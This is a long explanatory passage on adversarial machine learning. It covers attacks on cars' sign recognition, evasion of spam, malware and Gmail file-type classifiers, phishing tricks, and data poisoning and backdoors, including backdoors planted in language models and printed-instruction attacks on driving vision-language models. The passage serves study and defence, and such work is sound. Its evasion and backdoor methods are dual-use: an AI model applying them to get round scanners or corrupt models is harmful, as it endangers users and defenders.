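The tests took place in sunny weather at 5 miles per hour. Each combination had three runs, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence, since three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%. Failure in 28 combinations is much harder to explain by chance. However, the slow speed may have made it harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than 2 seconds at 40, so its camera had far more opportunities to recognise the sign than it would in ordinary traffic.

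### Systems that remember signs

The number of opportunities matters because many commercial systems, once they recognise a sign, keep treating it as present even if the camera fails to recognise it in later frames. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because it depends on the car's location. They found it in three of the four cars.

An attacker trying to hide a sign from a system with memory must succeed at every moment when the system looks for it, because one correct detection is enough to store the sign. An attacker trying to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. If the attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the chances of success for the whole approach are

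$$P(\text{hide})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If the system checks for a sign 20 times per approach, an attack that works 90% of the time on each check hides the sign throughout only 12% of approaches, since $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12. An attack that works 10% of the time on each check fakes a sign at least once on 88% of approaches. To succeed on half of all approaches, the attacker needs a success rate of 96.6% per check to hide a sign but only 3.4% to fake one.

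The threat implied by the 2017 results also depends on how a car combines its readings from several frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected it to take a majority vote. If each of 20 frames independently had an 84.8% chance of being misread, the majority would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. If a single "stop" reading were instead enough for the car to recognize the sign, and every failure of the attack produced such a reading, the stickers would hide the sign on less than 4% of approaches.

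Treating the 20 moments as independent is a simplification, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If the moments came in four groups of five, with the same outcome throughout each group, the 90% attack would hide the sign on 66% of approaches and the 10% attack would fake one on 34%. Faking would then be easier than hiding only because it needs a lower success rate at each moment, 16% rather than 84% for an even chance of success. A real system may also require several detections before it accepts a sign, which would make faking harder.

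Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory also resisted them, while the car that failed to show the stop sign had memory. Wang and colleagues therefore call it only "one potential major factor".

Poor transfer between networks is another likely reason. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack called SIB, which draws patterns that an object detector mistakes for a stop sign. In simulated scenes, it succeeded 98.6% of the time against the network it was made for, but only 20.4% of the time against one other network and less than 7% against six more. An attack's success rate on a surrogate network can therefore be a very poor guide to how well it will work on the real target.

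### Faking a sign on two commercial cars

Ma and colleagues designed DiffSign, an attack that transfers better. It uses a text-to-image generator to produce something like a street painting or an advertisement. The attack adjusts the generator's input until a surrogate object detector identifies a traffic sign in the picture. One term in the loss rewards this detection, and a second steers the picture away from obvious clues, such as the word "STOP". Without the detection term, the pictures fooled the surrogate less than 1% of the time, so prompting the generator for a modified sign was not enough.

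The researchers tested posters on cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a warning of children crossing. They placed the posters in front of the car or to the side of its path and drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. A passenger watching the displays saw the false sign appear in 97% of runs.

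This fits the arithmetic, because faking a sign needs only one success. It also shows that the failures in Wang and colleagues' tests do not carry over to newer attacks. But the evidence covers two cars and two types of sign on one sunny afternoon. It also does not directly compare hiding signs with faking them, because DiffSign only fakes signs and transfers better than older attacks. In other outdoor tests, an object detector detected a stop sign in Ma and colleagues' poster in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. If a car's system keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it, even the lower rate could be enough to make the sign appear on every approach.

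The displays also do not show what a car would do, so Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator. The false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten trials. Three versions of earlier attacks never made it stop, because it recognised them too late to react. The posters were not perfectly disguised. Of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign in them, compared with 90% for genuine signs, but only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

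### Other ways to mislead a driving system

A car may use more than one network to process the same scene. In a road test for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards a printed stop sign designed to evade its object detector. The attack worked at 25 and 20 metres, but a second network, which outlines each object, still detected the sign. The sign was optimised against only the first network, so the test does not show how the two would perform against an attack on both.

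Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which also read words, so attackers can try to influence them with printed instructions. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, describes an attack called CHAI that uses signs with instructions such as "Proceed". That sign failed on a model called DriveLM when the letters were black on neon green, but worked when they were yellow on a darker green. CHAI therefore searches first for effective words and then for the best colours, size and position. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports a success rate of 81.8% on DriveLM, and a case in which the model chose to turn left although pedestrians were crossing. These tests used simulations and a miniature car. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which studies how another vehicle could lure a self-driving car off its route, also used a small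 car, a Donkey Car, for its physical tests.

Researchers in Florida and Japan tested an attack on a full-sized vehicle at a closed site, but it targeted the vehicle's distance estimates rather than its sign recognition. A car with two cameras judges distance by matching points between their images, and a repeating pattern makes it easy to match the wrong points. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of that vehicle seem close enough to trigger automatic braking. Ordinary striped fences can cause similar errors.

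## How have spam, malware and file classifiers been evaded in use?

Spammers and malware writers attack classifiers to make money, whereas nearly all the attacks on road-sign classifiers came from researchers. They can also change more than someone putting stickers on a sign can, because they can add almost anything to a message or file without stopping it from working.

### Harmless words in spam

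In a statistical spam filter, words typical of legitimate mail can outweigh words typical of spam. By January 2004, spammers were padding their messages with random text. An article reposted on the mailing list Information Security News quotes Anthony Baxter, a developer of the open-source filter SpamBayes, who found such padding in at least half of the spam he looked at. Until shortly before then, he had seen it only once or twice a week.

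That month Graham-Cumming tested two forms of the trick on his own filter, POPFile. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages through. The programmer Paul Graham had predicted this in 2002. The words that help most are those unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names, which a spammer cannot know.

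The other form of the attack found those words by trial and error. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 spam messages with different random words to one user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message. Whenever a message got through, he used its added words to train a second filter, which eventually gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter. In modern terms, this was a query attack that trained a surrogate model. He called the attack impractical, and a mail program that blocks remote images stops it by cutting off the feedback.

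Spammers were therefore using the form of padding that failed against POPFile, though it may have worked better on other filters. In another 2004 test that Graham-Cumming reviews, adding 50 common English words got spam past SpamBayes but not past a filter called CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters also use.

### Harmless strings in malware

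A personal spam filter learns from one user's mail, but an antivirus company ships the same model to all its customers. An attacker who finds additions that evade the model can use them against every customer. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found such additions for Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

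Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's malware classifier. Its neural network used 7,000 features of each program, many of which depended on the text strings in the file. A separate mechanism accepted or blocked a short list of program families regardless of the network's score, and one accepted family was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to favour this game, so they appended the game's strings to a malicious file. The score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −852 to +999.

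The added strings did not affect how the program ran. Skylight Cyber cut them from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by keeping only those the model recognised. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. It also worked on 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files when the researchers added the strings repeatedly.

Cylance reported that the concatenation bypass of its antivirus products succeeded only 50% of the time in its own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, cites both this figure and a reported rate of about 85%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, an attacker with several malicious programs would probably get at least one through.

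Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight Cyber's post. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised the researchers for publishing without first warning the company. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow similar attacks. It based this judgement on experience with other neural networks, not on tests of the patched product. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition.

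The researchers had the complete model and could have computed gradients, but they never needed to.

### Why a pixel-style budget does not fit malware

Adding 60 kilobytes to a malicious file is a large change, but the file remains just as dangerous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual reasons for limiting the size of a change do not apply to malware. For an image, a small limit keeps the true class the same and makes the change hard for people to notice. But a file is malicious because of what it does, and nobody inspects its bytes by eye. Malware writers already use encryption and rewritten code to produce many variants of the same program.

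An attacker who changes a file to evade a classifier must keep the file working. The operating system has to recognise the file's type, often from its opening bytes, and the program that opens it needs consistent sizes, pointers and checksums. Researchers call this requirement a problem-space constraint, because it applies to the real object and not just to the numbers a classifier computes from it. An attack that works only on those numbers may require a combination of values that no working file could produce.

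Most formats still contain many blind spots, which are bytes that an attacker can change without affecting what the file does. Comments and descriptive labels are often blind spots. Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 such bytes in the first 2,048 bytes of most common binary files. They still count changed bytes in their experiments as a rough measure of difficulty and a way to compare defences, but a real attacker does not have to keep that count low.

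### Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail doesn't run every scanner on every attachment because detailed malware analysis is too slow and expensive. A fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, then decide which specialised scanner should examine the file. An attacker who makes Magika mislabel a malicious PDF may therefore avoid the PDF scanner, and a scanner for another file type, such as Windows programs, is not designed to find malicious content in a PDF.

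Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, in 512-byte blocks from the beginning, middle and end. Google had released it as open-source software, warning that it was not built to resist attacks, and was using the same parameters in Gmail. Anyone could therefore attack this part of Gmail with white-box access. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to search for word substitutions, so that it chose bytes instead.

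Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel about 90% of files in a test set of 1,130 files covering 113 types, but this attack ignored whether the altered files would still work. A second version changed only blind spots, where edits don't break the file, in seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. It needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and it always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

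The 90% is the success rate against Magika alone. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers used one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not detect it. They removed its ".pdf" extension, since Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner, and altered the file to fool older file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. This single delivery shows that the complete attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

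### Keeping part of the classifier secret

Google could make the attack harder by running a private model in Gmail that differed from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tested several such models against an attacker who knew the general design and could train surrogates on similar data. When the private model differed only in its random training seed, attacks developed on one surrogate fooled it 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% in the white-box setting. But an attacker who trained enough surrogates and attacked them all at once did almost as well as one who attacked the private model directly.

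Changing the network's architecture also helped mainly against attackers limited to one surrogate. Hiding which positions in a file the model reads was more effective at first. The researchers then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with different guesses about those positions, and the attack's success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first sent test files to narrow down the positions needed fewer surrogates.

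Another method, similarity unpairing, fine-tunes the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Attackers who trained enough of their own surrogates in the same way again needed to change far fewer bytes to succeed.

Adversarial training protected the model against small changes but made it less accurate on ordinary files. Training on changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on these files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered almost always succeeded.

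The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the private model, using one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that transforms data according to a secret key. The method is public, but Google keeps the key and the private model's parameters secret. An attacker can train surrogate models with other keys, but the same change to a file produces different scrambled bytes under each key, so a change that fools the surrogates is much less likely to fool the private model.

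Full AES has at least ten rounds and would make the bytes look random, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. In standard AES, one full round spreads a change in a single byte to four bytes of its 16-byte block, and two rounds spread it to all sixteen. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds, so they used only one, which adds less than a microsecond per file.

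An attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. This was a transfer attack, so the result is not directly comparable with the 90% at 13 bytes, which came from a white-box attack. A fairer comparison is with the hidden reading positions, which a large set of surrogates defeated more than 90% of the time. The defence is limited because many files have room for far more than 50 changes, and enough random changes can cause errors. An attacker who can search against the private model itself also does better than one who relies on transfer.

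### What attackers do to phishing detectors

Researchers carried out the Gmail attack, and there is little sign that criminals use similar methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their work and makes the same point about network intrusion detectors.

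Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 others and found old, simple tricks. The most common were an altered style for the imitated company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20).

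These pages give an incomplete picture of what attackers do. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) notes that without access to the detector, it is hard to verify that the visible tricks caused the errors. The company's selection process could also miss some attacks. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that blocks pages with a high phishing score, accepts those with a low score, and sends only those in between to human analysts. If an attacker computed a change that produced a low score, the page would never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

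A phishing page also has to deceive a person, which limits the attacker much as the need for a working file limits a malware writer. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded the commercial detector to 126 people, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing.

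Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested research detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023, then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four that relied on logos, visible differences such as a missing or recoloured logo accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. In the rest, the logo looked similar to the real one, which the researchers say could be a sign of deliberate manipulation. However, the attackers may not have designed their pages to evade these detectors. For example, up to 19% of a detector's misses involved outdated logos, which may just reflect an attacker's carelessness and an incomplete list of reference logos.

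Ji and colleagues also compared simple changes with computed ones, using the websites of 110 brands and imitations of their web addresses. A detector called Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the imitation pages when the logos were unchanged. Altering the logos with PGD lowered the rate to 58.3%, blurring them lowered it to 32.2%, and removing them lowered it to 11.4%. Removing a logo takes far less skill than computing a perturbation and was much more effective in this test, although a page without a logo may deceive fewer people.

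In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 5,181 malicious messages that got past commercial filters and that employees of five companies reported between January and October 2024. At least 270 contained a long series of line breaks followed by random text, like the padding in spam twenty years earlier. Another 35 contained QR codes with stray characters before the web address. Phones ignored the stray characters, but two of three leading email security products failed to find the link. Both vendors have since fixed the problem.

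Many attackers hid the phishing page from the classifier. Of 1,267 messages that led to fake login pages, 74.4% used Cloudflare Turnstile, a service that blocks automated visitors and so may keep security scanners from loading the page. The closest thing to an image perturbation was a 4-degree hue rotation applied to all the colours on 167 pages. Boulila and colleagues suggest that it may be meant to evade detectors that compare a page's appearance with the original, but it requires no gradient and no access to a model. Their sample contains only messages that employees noticed and reported, so it may miss the most convincing ones.

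### Protecting the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should study whole systems, because a model is usually only one part of the protection. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, where early layers block large-scale activity, including repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning model in the last layer. An attacker has to get past every layer. The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate, which makes it harder for the attacker to learn from each attempt. After the Cylance attack, the CERT Coordination Center similarly recommended that developers keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning.

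The Gmail attack shows that the benefit depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose an attacker misroutes a file with probability $r$, the correct scanner misses malware with probability $m$, and the wrong scanner never finds anything. The chance that the malware gets through is

$$P=r+(1-r)\,m$$

If $m$ is 5% and $r$ is 90%, this is 90.5%, and even a perfect PDF scanner would reduce it only to 90%. Lowering $r$ to 20% while $m$ stays at 5% reduces it to 24%. By contrast, if three independent scanners each examine every file and miss 10% of malware, only 0.1% gets past all three. Gmail's rules about file extensions were a second check of this kind. The researchers still got their PDF through, but they had to remove its extension, which would make the file harder for some victims to open.

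Whether criminals will start using gradients probably depends on how hard the alternatives are. Nasr and colleagues argue that gradients were the easier option against Gmail, because hiding malicious code from a specialised scanner takes laborious expert work, while the file-type model was free to download. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, by contrast, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues cite this to argue that researchers should count human effort as well as queries when they estimate how hard an attack is. Gmail's secret key stops only attackers with limited knowledge, but Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences of this kind because such attackers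 are more common.

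## How can a classifier be corrupted before it is deployed?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the classifier itself through the examples it learns from, whereas spammers and malware writers who evade a classifier leave it unchanged. The attacker may send mail that a filter later trains on, upload files to a service that security companies share, post pictures where a developer's software will collect them, or offer to train the model for the developer. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* cites research in which companies that work with machine learning feared poisoning more than any other threat. However, few cases have been documented, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is difficult because it requires some control over another party's training process.

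### What the attacker wants

A poisoner may want the classifier to make more errors in general, to misclassify one chosen input, or to misclassify any input that contains a trigger.

General degradation is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a single number and picks the class with the nearer average. Suppose class A values are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and class B values between 5 and 15. The averages are 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5, and the classifier makes no errors. The developer has 100 examples of class A, and an attacker adds 25 examples with a value of 10, falsely labeled as class A. The average of class A rises to 2 and the boundary moves to 6, so the classifier now mislabels a tenth of class B.

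One false example with a value of 202 would have moved the boundary as far as the 25 with a value of 10. A developer who plots the data would spot the 202 immediately, but the 25 could pass for ordinary labelling mistakes. Attackers often have to choose between a few extreme poisoned examples and many plausible ones.

An attacker who moves the boundary to cause one particular error also changes the class of other inputs. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is easier to corrupt in one place. Adding a training example at 12.3 with the false label A makes it misclassify 12.3 and a few values around it, but barely changes test accuracy. With a backdoor, the error depends on a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input.

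### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker's messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attack aims to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off.

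SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before a small correction for rare words, the score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.05. The attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain an entire dictionary. "Meeting" now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.51. Very common words move much less. A word found in half of all legitimate mail and a tenth of spam goes only from 0.17 to 0.19.

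Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack messages made up only 1% of the total, but they were very long. At 2% of the total, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length would clearly have hindered the attack.

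A focused attack needs far fewer words per message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing words the bid will probably include, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

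Padding spam with common English words can have a similar effect. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers at Dalhousie University added such words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

The best-documented attempts to corrupt a deployed filter aimed to get spam accepted. Gmail learns partly from users' corrections, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the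 previous one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service for sharing and scanning suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that classifiers trained on them would mislabel that family.

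### Poisons with correct labels

An attacker often controls an example but not its label. For instance, anyone can upload a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus signatures may determine its label. A poisoned example that works despite having the correct label is called a clean-label poison.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed how to make one for image classifiers in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a dog, $t$, as a fish. They start with an ordinary photograph of a fish, $b$, and look for an image

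$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The first term moves the image close to the dog in the network's internal representation, and the second keeps it looking like the fish. A person who sees $p$ labels it "fish", which is correct. When the developer trains the final layer on it, the boundary shifts to put $p$ on the fish side, and the dog photograph next to it ends up there too. The attacker does not need to alter the dog photograph at all.

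The attack suits transfer learning, in which a developer retrains only the last layers of an existing network for a new task, because the attacker can compute $\phi$ in advance. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, note that a single poison succeeded 100% of the time in that setting. If the developer retrains every layer, $\phi$ changes during training and the poison may no longer be close to its target. Later methods compute the poison against several networks at once to make it more likely to work on a network the attacker has not seen.

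### BadNets

A supplier who trains the whole model can poison as much of the data as they like. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied a developer who outsources training, or downloads a finished network, and accepts it if it scores well on private test images. The supplier wants the network to pass that test, but also wants to control its output whenever the input contains a trigger.

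Their first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, relabeled the copies as the digit they wanted, and trained a standard network on both the originals and the copies. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The network failed to give the planted label on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

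The researchers then trained an object detector on 8,612 pictures of US traffic, with signs classed as stop, speed limit or warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. They pasted a trigger onto stop signs in the training pictures and relabelled those signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs |
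|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Average clean accuracy hardly changed for two of the triggers, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A developer could notice this by comparing the network's accuracy on each class with that of an honestly trained network. However, developers who outsource training usually do so because they cannot easily train such a network themselves.

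Gu and colleagues also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A backdoor's trigger can therefore be something anyone can buy, which is a practical advantage over the computed stop-sign stickers, which needed a pattern designed around the classifier's weaknesses. One photograph does not show how reliably the trigger works across distances and angles.

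The backdoor partly survived transfer learning. The researchers took a network with a backdoor that caused random errors, kept its early layers, and retrained the rest on unpoisoned pictures of Swedish signs. On signs without the trigger, a yellow square, the new network's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network built the same way from one without a backdoor. On signs with the square, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Some neurons in the original network had become active only when the trigger was present. When the supplier multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20 before releasing the network, accuracy after retraining fell to 45.1% on signs with the square and 68.3% on signs without it.

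Text classifiers can also learn triggers, such as a rare string like "cf", a fixed sentence, or a Biblical writing style. If an attacker relabels a hateful post as harmless in a hate speech dataset, anyone inspecting the data can easily spot the mistake. The attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to posts that really are harmless, but the classifier is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the rest of the post already explains the label. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, made the attack more effective by training a surrogate model and choosing the correctly labelled texts that were hardest for it to classify, since the trigger is the best clue to the label in those texts.

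### How much poison is needed?

BadNets succeeded on digits when marked images made up 10% of the training set. A supplier can easily add that many, but someone who can only contribute data often can't. Outsiders can also tamper with training data through the web, because many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Vassilev and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of a public dataset.

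Poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data may be enough if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

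The finding carries over only partly to classifiers. In the closest experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Choosing between refusing and complying resembles a two-class decision, so a classifier built by fine-tuning a language model may well behave the same way. But they did not test one, and there is no reason to expect a threshold of 250 for other models or triggers. Many classifiers also have small training sets. In Kirci and Gursoy's hate speech data, 250 examples would be 3% of the 7,703 used for training.

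*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a simple classifier mathematically to find how strong a trigger must be when poisoned examples make up a share $\pi$ of one class. In a linear model, the poisoned examples tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. The trigger then moves a test input by $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the total effect grows as $\pi\alpha^2$. If the share of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to have the same effect. A model that learns its own features can develop a dedicated detector for the trigger, with an effect that grows as $\pi\alpha^4$, so the trigger needs to be only 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, networks that learned features could also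 be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with fixed features.

According to this theory, a fixed number of poisons becomes less effective as the clean data grows, but only slowly. With 20 times as much clean data, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger, but it may already have been much stronger than necessary, since a distinctive phrase followed by gibberish is unlike anything in ordinary text.

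A single poisoned example can be enough to corrupt a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier labels an input positive if its score is at least 0, genuine inputs score between −3 and 3, and one feature, like the corner pixel in the digit images, is 0 in all of them. The attacker adds one training example, labelled positive, with a value of 2 for that feature and 0 for the rest. With a common training method, the unused feature gets a weight of 0.5 and the other weights stay the same, so the classifier treats genuine inputs as before. But the attacker can now set the unused feature to 6 in any genuine input, which adds 3 to its score and makes the classifier label it positive.

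Peinemann and colleagues proved that this also works when every feature is in use, for linear models and for a simple type of neural network. The attacker chooses a random direction, which in many dimensions is almost at right angles to every training example. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the training method and the largest size of a genuine input, but not the training examples. The poison must be large enough to outweigh the chosen direction's small overlaps with all the genuine examples. For a linear classifier with 1,000 training examples and overlaps of up to 0.1, the proof requires a poison about 100 times as large as the largest genuine input, which would be as conspicuous as the value of 202 in the earlier example.

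Much smaller poisons worked in practice. On CIFAR-10, with the labels reduced to vehicles and animals, the poison was no larger than the largest photograph, and the network gave the attacker's label to every test image with the trigger. But the trigger was about four times as large as any photograph, so the altered inputs may not have been valid pictures. The researchers did not study whether a filter would catch the poison.

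### Removing poison and finding backdoors

Nelson and colleagues tested a defense against poisoned messages that measures the harm each message does. The defense trains a small spam filter with and without the message and compares the errors on 50 other messages. Every dictionary message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. A threshold between the two caught all the dictionary messages without any false alarms, although the experiment was small. The defense could not identify the focused attack, which targets a message that has not arrived yet.

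Backdoors are difficult to detect for a similar reason, since they do little harm until someone uses the trigger. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, searches for traces of the trigger in the network's internal representation. For each class, it finds the direction in which the training examples vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Suppose a class has 5,000 genuine examples with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts poisoned examples by 10 in one direction. With 500 poisoned examples, the variance in that direction is 9.3, which is easy to notice. With only 5, it is 1.1, which is easy to miss among the natural differences in variance between directions. Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that such methods work best when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. They also cite a study in which spectral signatures failed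 against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

A developer who has only the finished network can search for the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) uses gradients to compute the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it probably has a backdoor. The developer can then remove the neurons that respond to the patch or retrain the network. The method was designed for small triggers in a fixed position, not for triggers such as a writing style, a reflection across the whole picture or a pattern that changes with the input.

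Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of poisons cannot change a decision. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If 70 of 100 models vote "spam" and 30 vote "legitimate", 19 poisons cannot change the result, because even if each one flips a vote, the count is still 51 to 49. The drawback is that each model trains on only a hundredth of the data. To withstand 250 poisons, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. With 50,000 training examples, each model would train on about 100.

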